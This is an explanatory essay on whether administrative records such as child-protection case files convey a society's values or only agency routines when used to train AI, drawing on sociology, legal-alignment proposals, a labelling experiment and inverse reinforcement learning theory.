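# Do administrative records encode societal values or institutional habits when used to train AI?

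## What is an administrative record, and what could it say about a society's values?

An administrative record is data that a public agency creates in the course of its work, such as a referral, an arrest, a benefit decision or a court order. Agencies write these records to assign cases, pay claims or account for money. The records are also used to train statistical models that score people, for instance by the risk that a child will come to harm or that a benefit claim is fraudulent. More ambitiously, some researchers hope that the products of public institutions can provide evidence of what a society values, from which an AI system could learn.

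Whether a model can learn a society's values from administrative records depends on what the records contain. A hundred thousand decisions may reflect a society's considered judgements about when the state should intervene in a family or refuse a claim. They may also reflect the routines of overworked offices, or little more than where officials chose to look. All of these produce regular patterns, and training a model does not separate one kind from another.

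### From a neighbour's call to a row in a database

Child protection in the United States is a convenient example because the federal government publishes a lot about how its data are produced. Suppose a neighbour hears a four-year-old crying on several evenings and sees no adult come home until late.

The neighbour first decides whether to report. If she doesn't, no agency learns of those evenings and no record exists. Friends, neighbours, relatives and other nonprofessionals submitted only 14.8 per cent of reports in 2023, while professionals such as teachers and police officers submitted 70.9 per cent, according to the Children's Bureau's annual federal compilation, *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). The law also affects whether she reports. Texas banned anonymous reports shortly before fiscal 2024 began, and its referrals fell that year from 249,283 to 233,112, according to Child Welfare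 Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blogger's critical reading of that year's federal figures.

If she does call, an intake worker takes over. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Child Protective Services Report Intake and Screening Process* (2022) describes the steps in one state. The worker fills in a form while asking detailed questions, applies a screening tool, checks that the child lives in the county, sets a deadline for first contact (at once, within 24 hours or within 72) and chooses between an investigation and a family assessment. The worker considers whether the allegations, if true, would meet the legal definition of maltreatment. Establishing whether they are true comes later, and *CWS Intake Information* (2018), a county's procedure for its screening staff, requires no proof of abuse at this point. The narrative that goes into the file is the screener's written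 version of what the caller said on the telephone.

A referral that the agency decides to pursue is "screened in" and becomes a report. According to Child Welfare Monitor, agencies screened in 47.1 per cent of about 4.365 million referrals in fiscal 2024, down from 57.6 per cent in 2017. The total is partly an estimate, because a few states cannot count the referrals they turn away and the federal government estimates the missing numbers. The state-reported referrals in CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) add up to 4,087,496.

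Next a caseworker visits, talks to the parents, the child and perhaps a doctor or teacher, and makes a finding. "Substantiated" typically means that the caseworker believes maltreatment, as state law defines it, occurred. *How the Child Welfare System Works*, from the Kansas Office of the Child Advocate, explains that "unsubstantiated" covers both a lack of evidence and conduct outside the legal definition, so it does not mean that nothing happened. Some states send lower-risk families to an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family's needs and nobody rules on maltreatment. If the agency wants to compel the parents or keep the child elsewhere, it goes to a juvenile court, where a judge hears evidence. This is usually the first time anyone outside the agency tests its account.

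Finally, the state converts its file into a federal format. The Children's Bureau collects the resulting dataset, which has one row for each child on each report. Each row includes the child's demographics, the type of maltreatment, the finding, the risk factors and the services provided. Only cases that reached a finding get a row. If the screener had turned the neighbour away, her call would appear in the national data only as part of a state total, or not at all.

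The row has no field for the households nobody called about, the doubts a screener had but did not type, or the number of calls waiting that evening. Practice Notes, a publication for child welfare workers in North Carolina, warns that poor documentation "effectively erases good social work". The row can also change later, because states resubmit earlier years when they find errors, when policy changes and when a court overturns a finding.

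### What a model learns from the row

To train a model, an analyst divides each past case into features and a label. Features are things the agency knows when it needs the prediction, such as the child's age or the number of earlier referrals. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, for example whether the agency substantiated the report (1) or did not (0). One of the simplest models, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

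score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

Training adjusts the constant b and the weights w until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. If the model is well calibrated, about a fifth of the cases that score 0.2 will have the label 1. The agency then picks a threshold and acts on the cases that score above it.

Public-sector models are often about this simple. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 practitioners in five countries and found that many of the systems in use were logistic regressions or random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. One contractor, building a knife-crime score for a police force, started with 18,000 variables and cut them to eight so that people could understand how the score worked. A police modeller's system for predicting road accidents looked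 almost perfectly accurate because very few of its 40 million records were crashes, but only one in five of the accidents it predicted happened.

That last figure depends on where the threshold is set. A lower threshold identifies more children in danger but also sends investigators to more blameless families. Somebody has to decide how many needless visits are worth one injury avoided, and no amount of data in the records can settle that value judgement.

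There is a deeper difficulty with the label. No database records maltreatment as such, so the finding serves as a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for something unrecorded. Write z = 1 if maltreatment took place and y = 1 if the agency substantiated it. Then

P(y=1 | x) = P(y=1 | z=1, x) · P(z=1 | x) + P(y=1 | z=0, x) · P(z=0 | x)

The agency wants to know P(z=1 | x), the chance of maltreatment given the features. Training estimates the left-hand side, which also depends on how often the agency confirms real maltreatment and how often it finds maltreatment that never happened. Those two rates depend on the agency and on whether people call it, and we can't separate them from the chance of maltreatment using the labels alone.

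In fiscal 2024, New Jersey recorded 1.2 child victims per 1,000 children and Maine recorded 15.4, but according to Child Welfare Monitor, Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times as much abuse and neglect. A model that predicted which American children would be recorded as victims, with state as a feature, would still put the average child in Maine at nearly thirteen times the risk of one in New Jersey, and it would be predicting the label correctly. Using a different label doesn't remove the problem. The screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, which officials also decide. Some outcomes also exist only for people about whom an official made a certain decision, a problem called selective labels.

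### Fact, judgement and trace

Suppose the four-year-old's row reads "neglect, substantiated", which the database stores as a single code. That code records a fact about the household, that the child was alone on certain evenings. It also records an official's judgement that leaving a child of that age alone for that long counts as neglect, and that the evidence supports the finding. The code also reflects how the agency works, because the county had an investigator free and no alternative response to which it could have sent the family.

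Sometimes an agency's way of sorting cases shapes the record more than anything else does. Pennsylvania sends less serious neglect cases to a separate service, which doesn't report them to the national dataset. In 2024 that service received 176,496 reports, while the child protective service, whose cases are included, received 41,070. The missing cases reflect how Pennsylvania divides the work, so their absence is not evidence that parents there seldom commit milder neglect or that Pennsylvanians don't mind it.

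The part of a record that bears on values is its normative signal, meaning information about what ought to be done, as distinct from what officials did or what happened. Facts about a household carry no normative signal by themselves. The judgement is the most likely place to find it, though a trace can carry some too. For example, a 24-hour deadline for urgent cases is office procedure, but it also reflects somebody's considered view that certain children should not wait.

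### Statistics as a measure of the organisation

Sociologists debated a version of this question long before anyone trained a model on administrative records. Robert Merton, who explained deviant behaviour by pressures in the social structure, distrusted official figures partly because successive layers of error separated the act from its record. In a 1963 paper, *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics*, Kitsuse and Cicourel distinguished the processes that produce behaviour from those that produce rates. A boy who breaks a window counts towards the juvenile delinquency rate only if someone defines the act as delinquent and someone classifies and records it. Kitsuse and Cicourel wrote that the people who start this process range from the neighbourhood gossip to law enforcement officials. The rates are therefore indices of what organisations do, and missing cases are errors only if the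 rates are meant to measure something else.

Their most striking evidence is in a footnote. Cicourel was studying juvenile justice in two Californian communities of about 100,000 people each. The one with the higher rate of adult crime had 3,200 suspected or confirmed juvenile cases and two juvenile officers. The other had about 8,000 cases and five officers. Both had about 1,600 cases per officer, as one would expect if the number of cases depended on how many officers were available to record them. Two towns are too few to prove much, though, and a town with more delinquency might well hire more officers.

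*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) attributes such patterns to the working conditions of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court staff, who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion and far too many clients. They are trained to respond to individuals, but their caseloads make this impossible, so they process people by category, which at best is tolerably fair and at worst is favouritism and stereotyping. Lipsky argues that these workers' decisions, routines and coping devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out". It may therefore be hard to infer a society's values from the records, because they could accurately describe policy as citizens experienced it even if no voter or legislator ever chose that policy.

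Not everyone accepts that front-line staff still have this much discretion. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* relates the argument that procedures, budgets and surveillance have since taken it away, though it credits Lipsky with foreseeing that management would not make public services run smoothly. The more important reservation here seems to be that discretion may involve a good deal of moral judgement as well as habit. Veale and colleagues draw on research in public administration to argue that officials exercise public-service values mainly where the rules leave them a choice. A caseworker who gives an exhausted mother another week may be taking a shortcut or doing exactly what the public would want, and the administrative record would be the same in either case.

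### Real events and binding decisions

Kitsuse and Cicourel wrote explicitly that the behaviour has a factual basis and that its causes are a proper subject for sociology, so it would go too far to treat the records as only the agency's view of itself. Others kept to the older aim of measuring the behaviour. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes the history of criminal statistics as a search for a measure of criminality, with growing concern about crimes that never reach the figures. The idea of a dark figure assumes a true total from which something is missing. On that view, an incomplete record is a poor instrument that can be improved.

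The two views still conflict over recent figures. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and colleagues, 2026) considers whether recorded maltreatment has declined only because people have become less willing to report it, and answers that reports have risen while confirmed cases have fallen. This is a good answer to the doubt about reporting, but it leaves out how agencies handle the reports they receive. New York now requires "a fair preponderance of the evidence" for a finding, where "some credible evidence" used to be enough, and Texas has narrowed its definition of neglect. But stricter proof does not fully fit the national figures either. Child Welfare Monitor shows that, among children who received a response, the share whom agencies found to be victims fell from 16.8 per cent in 2018 to 15.8 per cent in 2024. The "unsubstantiated" share, which stricter proof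 should have raised, stayed at about 56 per cent. Probably both families and agencies changed, but nobody can tell from this series alone how much each contributed.

Some records affect what happens as well as describing it. When a court order places a child with her grandmother, the child lives there because of the order. Kitsuse and Cicourel made a similar point about convictions: the state may lawfully imprison a convicted offender, while someone merely "known to the police" stays free, even if both did the same thing. When a court acts under a statute and binds a person, a public institution has taken a position on what should happen, with the society's authority behind it. This is the best reason to look for a society's values in state records.

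### Telling a value from a habit

A societal value is a priority that members of a society would endorse on reflection, or have authorised through a legitimate public process. An institutional habit is a pattern in an agency's decisions that comes from its routines, workload, incentives or staff rather than from a priority anyone endorsed. A priority can meet one condition for a societal value without meeting the other. For example, the Texas legislature authorised its narrower definition of neglect, but such changes are disputed. Child Welfare Monitor attributes them to an ideology that puts scaling back intervention ahead of protecting children, while supporters of the wider movement believe that findings of neglect often reflect poverty. Researchers can look up whether a priority was authorised, but it is much harder to establish whether people would endorse it on reflection, and they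 may reflect and still disagree.

The easiest test, then, is whether anyone with public authority chose the pattern. New York's evidence standard passes, but local practice often will not. For example, an evaluation for the North Carolina General Assembly recommended forbidding counties to use their own intake screening policies, under which the same call could be subject to different rules in different counties. The test is weak where statutes are vague, and much of what officials do is not clearly inside or outside them.

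Another test is whether several officials, given the same case and not allowed to confer, make the same decision. The North Carolina evaluation proposed something similar, using hypothetical vignettes to check how well screening workers understood policy. If experienced staff are evenly divided, an individual decision in the file mainly reflects which official handled the case. Agreement proves less than disagreement, because people who trained together can agree because of a shared prejudice as well as a shared principle.

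One can also ask whether the decision survives appeal and reflection. A finding that a court overturns was a poor guide to what the law required, and some corrections reach the files when data are resubmitted. But most decisions are never challenged, and a parent without a lawyer may not contest a bad one. Reflection goes further than appeal, since it means showing officials or the public the pattern across thousands of cases and asking whether they would defend it.

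The remaining test is whether the pattern holds when workload or staffing changes. If substantiations fall whenever two investigators resign, the count depends on staffing, much as it seems to have done in Cicourel's two communities. But scarcity can also reveal priorities. An agency with half its staff will open fewer cases whatever its values. If it still answers every call about an infant and lets the calls about truancy wait, the order in which it cuts back may be the best evidence of its values in the file.

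## Why look to the state's data for values at all?

An AI system that has to act among people who disagree could reasonably start from the decisions those people already live under, including the ones they voted against. A court's custody order binds even the relatives who think it wrong, whereas a philosophical theory doesn't bind people who reject it and a survey answer doesn't bind anyone.

### Law as a source of values

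Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023), a law review article, makes this case for AI alignment, the work of designing AI systems to act in line with people's intentions and values. Nobody can list the right action for every situation a system will meet, so developers train it on some situations and hope that it generalises to the rest. Legislators and the parties to a contract have the same difficulty, and lawyers have long dealt with it by using standards as well as rules. The rule "do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is clear but gives the wrong result when a passenger is dying on the way to hospital, while the vaguer standard "drive reasonably" extends to cases that nobody foresaw. Nay wants AI systems to learn how courts apply such standards.

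In the other half of the proposal, Nay treats public law as a record of what a society wants its members not to do to one another. Democratic lawmaking, unlike ethics, has a procedure for collecting people's preferences, combining them into a decision and revising it later. Even if every developer agreed on one moral theory, they would have no way to get everyone else to accept it and no agreed way to amend it as moral views changed. Datasets of moral judgements collected from online volunteers have a similar weakness, because nobody authorised the volunteers to speak for anyone else.

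Nay relies on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's argument that statutes reflect what citizens think. Legislators who misjudge public opinion risk losing their seats, so they have good reason to gauge it carefully, and the statutes they pass are in effect a summary of the available polls. A statute can convey an attitude, as a ban on employment discrimination against LGBT workers does, or a view about risk, as a ban on using a phone while driving does. Some laws, such as the one that settles which side of the road to drive on, convey neither.

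This argument works best for prominent laws. Nay points out that pollsters rarely ask about local or obscure matters, and sees this as an advantage of legislation. But legislators have no polls to summarise on those matters, and if they misjudge public opinion, few voters will notice.

Nay's article also describes a system that converts court opinions into data that could be used for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial which actions earn reward. The system turns each opinion into a series of states, actions and rewards. In one case, M&T Bank bought another company, Wilmington Trust, and then added six of that company's expensive and poorly performing funds to the retirement plan it sponsored for its own employees. The system records the plan as the state, adding the funds as the action, and "negative" as the reward, because that was the court's view. It records the reward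 for appointing and removing committee members as "unsure". With enough such examples, a model might learn how a fiduciary, someone legally bound to put another person's interests first, ought to behave.

Nearly all the material Nay proposes to use is text that states a norm or explains how to apply one: constitutions, statutes, agency regulations, court opinions, contracts, casebooks and feedback from practising lawyers. Nay mentions enforcement only briefly, as a set of consequences that can serve as "data points for AI". The example Nay develops is a default rule of fiduciary law, under which gains from the relationship belong to the client unless the parties agree otherwise. This is a norm about remedies that a student could read in a textbook, and it doesn't show how often anyone enforced it. Economists have gone further in inferring values from policy by estimating the welfare weights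 a programme implies, meaning how much it counts a benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another.

Nay acknowledges that law partly reflects who held power when it was made, and that many past legal actions embody prejudice or partisanship. Nay proposes giving more weight to legal data that better express people's current views, including those of historically marginalised groups, but leaves the method for future research. It is hard to see how this would work without an independent measure of what people value, and having such a measure would reduce our need for the law as a source.

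### Legal alignment as a lower bound

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey work of this kind and divide it into three pathways. The first uses the content of law as a target, so that an AI agent building a website would respect copyright whether or not copyright law formally applies to software agents. The second borrows methods of legal interpretation. Suppose a user asks a system to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, and the system's only instruction on the matter is to "respect privacy". The system could consider how similar cases were resolved and what the instruction was for, much as a judge would with a vague statute. The third copies legal structures. An assistant that handles someone's money could follow the law of agency, which would require it to stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its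 instructions are unclear.

Only the pathway that uses legal content takes values from the law. The other two use lawyers' techniques, which could be applied to norms from any source.

The main attraction for Kolt and colleagues is legitimacy. In a democracy under the rule of law, people can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and sit on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for what they decide. Kolt and colleagues say lawmaking works this way "at least in principle", which is an important qualification, but it still differs from current practice in AI. Developers mostly align their systems with principles they write themselves, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec, and the public has little say in them. The values in these documents can also conflict. OpenAI has tried to deal with this by ranking its rules and Anthropic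 by revising its constitution, but Kolt and colleagues think hard cases remain.

The other common source is user preferences, which developers collect by having people rate a model's answers. Ratings can reward flattery, and pleasing one user can harm someone else. Nay similarly points out that some people would instruct an AI system to harm others. Still, both sources have advantages over law. A company can write a principle for a situation that no legislature has considered, and a person's own preferences are usually better evidence than any statute of what would help that person.

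Kolt and colleagues accept this, and claim only that legal alignment is a lower bound, necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Law doesn't cover much of what people care about. It can also be too strict, since breaking it is sometimes excusable and occasionally admirable, as in civil disobedience. They say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they are less sure about a tax law that mainly harms a minority without the political power to change it. A system that chose for itself which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law, so they suggest international human rights as one possible guide. This complicates the idea of a lower bound, because a system that must sometimes refuse to follow a law needs to get its reasons for refusing from somewhere other than that law.

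### From the statute book to the case file

A statute states a norm, and a reasoned court opinion explains how and why the norm applies. A case file records what officials did with one family or claimant, and an enforcement count adds up many such decisions. The arguments of Nay and of Kolt and colleagues are mostly about statutes and opinions. Administrative datasets consist mostly of case files and counts, so the arguments may not hold for them.

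Public authorisation of a law extends only partly to the decisions made under it. A legislature that defines neglect also authorises an agency to decide which children are neglected, but it doesn't approve the individual decisions and may never see the pattern they form. Fear of the voters may keep a statutory definition close to public opinion, but it has much less influence on the code a caseworker enters after a visit.

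Reason-giving carries over less well into the data. Kolt and colleagues note that in American administrative law the legality of a decision depends on the reasons given for it. But Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) observe in *Judging facts, judging norms* that for many decisions, such as refusing a tax deduction, agencies give reasons only if someone objects. Even when a caseworker has written a careful explanation, the row in a training dataset may contain only "neglect, substantiated".

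Records also lack one of the law's most attractive features, its ability to change. When New York raised the standard of proof for a finding of maltreatment and Texas narrowed its definition of neglect, anyone could look up the new law, but earlier findings still reflected the old one. A model trained on ten years of findings would therefore learn a mix of legal standards, including some the state had deliberately abandoned.

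Court opinions are a poor sample too, because an opinion exists only if somebody brought a case. But an opinion doesn't have to be typical to state the law correctly, and a single ruling from a high court can settle a question for everyone. An enforcement count has no such authority. Anything we infer about values from it depends on how often officials did one thing rather than another, so it matters a great deal which cases were counted.

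Kolt and colleagues nevertheless supply a good argument for looking at enforcement, while discussing something else. Legislators write most laws expecting officials to enforce them only partially. An autonomous vehicle that obeyed every traffic law perfectly might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers tacitly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency. If so, statutes overstate what society wants, and a system that learned only from them would be too rigid. Learning from the cases that officials let pass could correct this.

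The difficulty is in identifying those cases. Suppose a road has a limit of 60 miles per hour and the police records show very few tickets for driving at 65. For any given speed,

tickets = drivers at that speed × share whom officers observe × share of those observed who get a ticket

Only the last factor has much to do with tolerance. The count would also be low if few people drove at 65, or if the police rarely patrolled that road. Even if we knew that officers saw hundreds of drivers at 65 and ticketed almost none, we could not tell whether this reflected a shared view that 65 is harmless or a dislike of paperwork. They may also have been lenient with some drivers and strict with others. The gap between the written law and its recorded enforcement therefore contains some of the information useful to a value-learner, but the ticket file alone doesn't show how much of the gap anyone endorsed.

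### Labelling facts and judging violations

Perhaps the records do not need to supply the norm. A designer could take the norm from the statute and the facts from the file, and have a program combine them. If the file shows that a four-year-old was alone until late, and the law treats this as neglect, the program would report neglect.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested this kind of inference in an experiment. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, later contributed to the legal alignment survey. The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. The dog code, for instance, excluded any dog that was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers collected 2,000 images or texts for each code and recruited 3,373 people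 to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

People in the descriptive condition said whether each of the three features was present in an item, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting any item with at least one feature as a violation. People in the normative condition read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition. Since having any one of the features was enough to violate the code, and nothing else was, the two methods should have given the same results.

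In all four settings, descriptive answers produced more violations than people's direct judgments of violations did. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 per cent of individual meals but only 3.5 per cent of comments. Significant differences were more common where people disagreed about the facts, reaching 63 per cent of the contentious meals. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were also less willing to say that the feature was present.

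The researchers checked some simpler explanations. One was that people interpret "high skin exposure" differently once they know the clothes are for an office. To test this, the researchers told a further group the setting but not the code, and that group's answers still differed significantly from the normative ones. Asking for the verdict before or after the facts made no significant difference, and neither did asking about compliance instead of violation.

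They then trained models on each kind of label and compared their predictions on new items with the answers of people who had judged violations directly. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted violations more often in all four settings. On average, using the wrong kind of label reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. Results for the comments varied a lot between training runs, so some of those differences were not statistically significant.

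Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer might harm someone. A little decision theory shows how this would work. Let p be a labeller's confidence that the prohibited feature is present, c₁ the cost of wrongly finding a violation and c₂ the cost of missing a real one. Finding a violation has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁, and finding none has an expected cost of pc₂. The labeller should therefore find a violation only if

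p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a wrongful finding and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for finding a violation is a probability of 0.5. If a wrongful finding is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75. Two labellers could then agree on how likely a dog is to be aggressive and still give different answers, because one was describing the dog and the other was deciding whether it could stay. On this account, a verdict contains some information about values that a description lacks, namely how the labeller weighed the two mistakes. The experiment did not measure that weighting, however, so the explanation is only a hypothesis.

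### What this means for official records

Many fields in an administrative record look like descriptive labels. A child welfare file may list risk factors, earlier referrals and who was at home. If a program applied a fixed rule to those fields, its findings would probably differ from those of caseworkers who judged the same families directly, and in doubtful cases they might differ often. If the aim is to reproduce official judgement, the recorded finding is a better label than one derived from the facts by rule, because a person made that judgement.

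The facts in a file may not be purely descriptive either. A caseworker who records that a home was unsafe usually knows the consequences, so she is closer to the people who read the code than to those who only described dogs. If she is reluctant to make a finding, she may also be reluctant to tick the box that would support it. Another agency might fill in the same box at intake, before anyone has considered a verdict. A field with the same name could then mean rather different things in the two datasets.

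Describing and judging probably produce different labels in public agencies too, but the direction of the difference could depend on the agency and on which mistakes it punishes. These results therefore don't show that models trained on official facts will always be too harsh. The participants judged photographs, meals and comments under invented rules, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. The researchers also chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present. A caseworker who fears missing a child in danger may think a missed case much worse than a needless investigation. By the same formula, her threshold would then fall below 0.5, and she would find more violations than a neutral description of the facts would suggest.

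Predictions of future events raise a related problem. COMPAS, an American tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, is trained on whether people were arrested again, which Balagopalan and colleagues describe as a biased proxy for reoffending. Even if the tool predicted reoffending perfectly, a judge would still have to decide whether the likely harm justified detention.

They recommend collecting new judgements from people working under conditions designed to limit bias, rather than simply reusing past decisions, though they acknowledge that this costs much more. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, an account of the study for general readers, likewise warns against using observational data to train models that adjudicate merely because such data are easy to obtain. But a panel recruited to make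 careful judgements has no public mandate, which was the main reason for turning to the state. Official decisions have that mandate but may be biased or careless, so either choice involves a trade-off.

Later studies have put similar questions to language models instead of comparing human labels. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' judgements about whether someone broke a rule depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people's do. Changing the instructions or the answer scale shifted the models' ratings, but this pattern remained, even in smaller and cheaper models. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 697 scenarios, each involving a choice between a member of a privileged group and a member of a marginalised one. It pairs questions about what is likely to happen with questions about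 what ought to happen. A model that distinguishes between them can predict that the privileged candidate will be chosen without recommending that choice.

If a language model can apply a written rule in light of its purpose, designers have less need for old case files to teach it what the rule means. The files would be useful mainly for questions the text leaves open, such as how much doubt should prevent a finding, which breaches officials should overlook, and whose case should come first when there isn't time for all of them.

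## Can values be told apart from mistakes and routines in a record of decisions?

If an office cannot investigate every family, the cases it chooses seem to show what it cares about. A simple model makes this idea precise. Let p be the probability that a child will come to harm unless someone investigates, V the value the office puts on preventing that harm, and C the cost of an investigation, in staff time and in distress to the family. The office investigates when

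pV ≥ C

or, equivalently, when p is at least C/V. The more an office values preventing a harm, the less likely the harm has to be before it acts.

Suppose the files show that an office investigates families in group A whenever p is at least 0.1, and families in group B only when p is at least 0.2. (Real files don't contain p, so the real problem is harder.) The office appears to value the safety of group A's children twice as much as the safety of group B's.

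### Three ways to produce the same file

That may be correct. If C is 1, and V is 10 for group A and 5 for group B, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. The staff might have a good reason for the difference, for example that the children in group A are infants, or they might care less about group B.

The office might instead value all the children equally, with V at 5, but overestimate the risk to those in group A. If staff think that risk is twice what it really is, they treat a p of 0.1 as 0.2, and 0.2 × 5 is again 1.

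The staff might also have accurate beliefs and equal concern for everyone but be following an old rule. Perhaps the local hospital once complained, and a manager told staff to investigate every hospital referral with a p of 0.1 or more. If group A's families all reach the office through the hospital and group B's never do, the files will look exactly the same.

More generally, let b be the factor by which staff overestimate the risk to a group. The threshold for that group is then

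C / (bV)

Even if we know no special rule applies, we can learn only this ratio from the files. Doubling V, doubling b and halving C all have the same effect, so group A's families might simply live closer to the office and cost less to visit.

The explanation matters to anyone who wants to learn from the files. Suppose a family in group A has a p of 0.15. If the office values those children more, investigating serves its values. If it has overestimated the risk, investigating is a mistake by its own standards, because 0.15 × 5 is less than 1. A model that imitates the recorded decisions will recommend an investigation either way.

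Collecting more files of the same kind doesn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which considers how to learn a person's preferences from an archive, gives a short proof that applies here. Suppose a program reads any number of these files and recommends investigating this family with probability q. It is right with probability q if the office values group A's children more, and with probability 1 − q if the office overestimates their risk. These probabilities cannot both be more than a half, so in one of the two cases the program is wrong at least half the time.

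The explanations could be told apart if the staff received accurate risk scores and trusted them. An office that had overestimated the risk would raise its threshold for group A to 0.2, while one that values those children more would keep it at 0.1. An office with the hospital rule would also keep it at 0.1, but it would treat a group B family the same way if the hospital referred them. The explanations therefore lead to different decisions only in situations that the existing files don't contain.

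### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's decisions and infers a reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, that the person seems to be trying to maximise. Economists do much the same under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest published application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

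Both fields usually assume that people choose well, or nearly well, given what they want. Even then, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the person's state. For example, an office that gained some reward for opening a case and lost the same amount, increased to offset the delay, for closing it would act just like an office that did neither.

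The difficulty is greater if the people may be choosing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about such a person's reward function. They assumed that the observer already knows the person's policy π, which is the action the person would take in every possible situation. This removes any problem of scarce data. They then split the policy into two parts:

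- a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1
- a planner F, which turns any reward function into a policy, and so contains all the person's skill, biases and habits

A planner F and a reward function R explain a policy π if F(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner F such that F(R) = π. To prove it, let F be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then F(R) = π.

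Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it implies that the office's complete record is compatible with a wish to protect children, a wish to harm them or a wish to keep the car park empty, as long as we attribute the right degree of incompetence to the staff. If an AI system knew only the policy, then whatever it did, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some possible reward function. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

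### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Countless theories fit any set of observations, and scientists normally set aside contrived ones like these by preferring simple theories, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising argument is that this principle doesn't work here.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, each of which explains any policy perfectly. In terms of the office, they are as follows:

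- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner produces π regardless. The office wants nothing and just follows its manual.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The office wants to do exactly what it does.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The office dislikes everything it does and always chooses what it likes least.

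The office's whole record is institutional habit if the office wants nothing, and an expression of its values if it wants to do exactly what it does. Both explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. For any pair that explains the policy, running the planner on the reward function gives π, so no such pair can be much shorter than π itself. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines to π. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no real difference.

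We could exclude these particular pairs by hand, but another problem would remain. For any planner F, define its negative by (−F)(R) = F(−R). Then

(−F)(−R) = F(R) = π

If a sensible account of the office is that it tries to protect children and makes certain mistakes, an almost equally short account is that it tries to harm them and fails in a way that produces the same decisions. If this reversed account takes two more bits to write down, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, it starts out a quarter as probable as the sensible one. Because both accounts predict the same decisions, no future file will change that ratio.

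The office's degenerate explanations all predict the same thing, so they are harmless if we only want to predict what it will do. They matter when we want to help the office achieve its aims, because we then have to know which part of the explanation is the aim. The argument is therefore compatible with physicists' success in finding better laws, even though someone could describe the universe as starting from nothing and obeying one long law that lists every event.

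Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, at least in any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the explanation people would accept is more complex. For instance, it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. But human behaviour is itself complicated, and a description of people's real aims and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the reversed explanation would be nearly as short.

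### What an assumption about values adds

People judge each other's aims, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we didn't learn by observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

They illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If we could inspect her reasoning and understood it correctly, we might see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob. We could also watch her play when she knows what he holds, but interpreting that would again depend on assumptions about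 how people pursue what they want.

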